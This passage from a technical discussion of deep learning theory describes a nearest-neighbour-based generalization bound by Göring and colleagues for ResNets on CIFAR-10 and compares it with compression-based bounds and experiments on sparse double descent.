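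Göring and colleagues avoid description length in a different way and get much tighter bounds. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. On the fifth, they measure how often a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the network's last hidden layer is wrong, and how often it disagrees with the network. They then use unlabelled images to measure how often the network disagrees with one trained on all the data. Adding the bounds on these three rates gives a bound on the test error of the network trained on all the data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the bound is 8.0 percentage points above the measured test error. For the larger ResNet-50, it is 12.4%, compared with 58.2% for the best data-independent compression bound.

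The comparison is uneven because the fifth part of the training set acts as held-out data. One could also use its labels to measure the first network's error directly. That error is never larger than the sum of the first two measured rates, so the nearest-neighbour step loosens the limit. The step's purpose is diagnostic.

Göring and colleagues tested a possible cause by changing training so that images of the same class no longer lay close together in the last hidden layer. The networks still fitted every training image but no longer did well on new ones. Compression research lacks an equally direct experiment that changes description length while keeping the data, architecture and training error the same. Experiments on sparse double descent come close, and in them the network with the shorter description has the higher test error.
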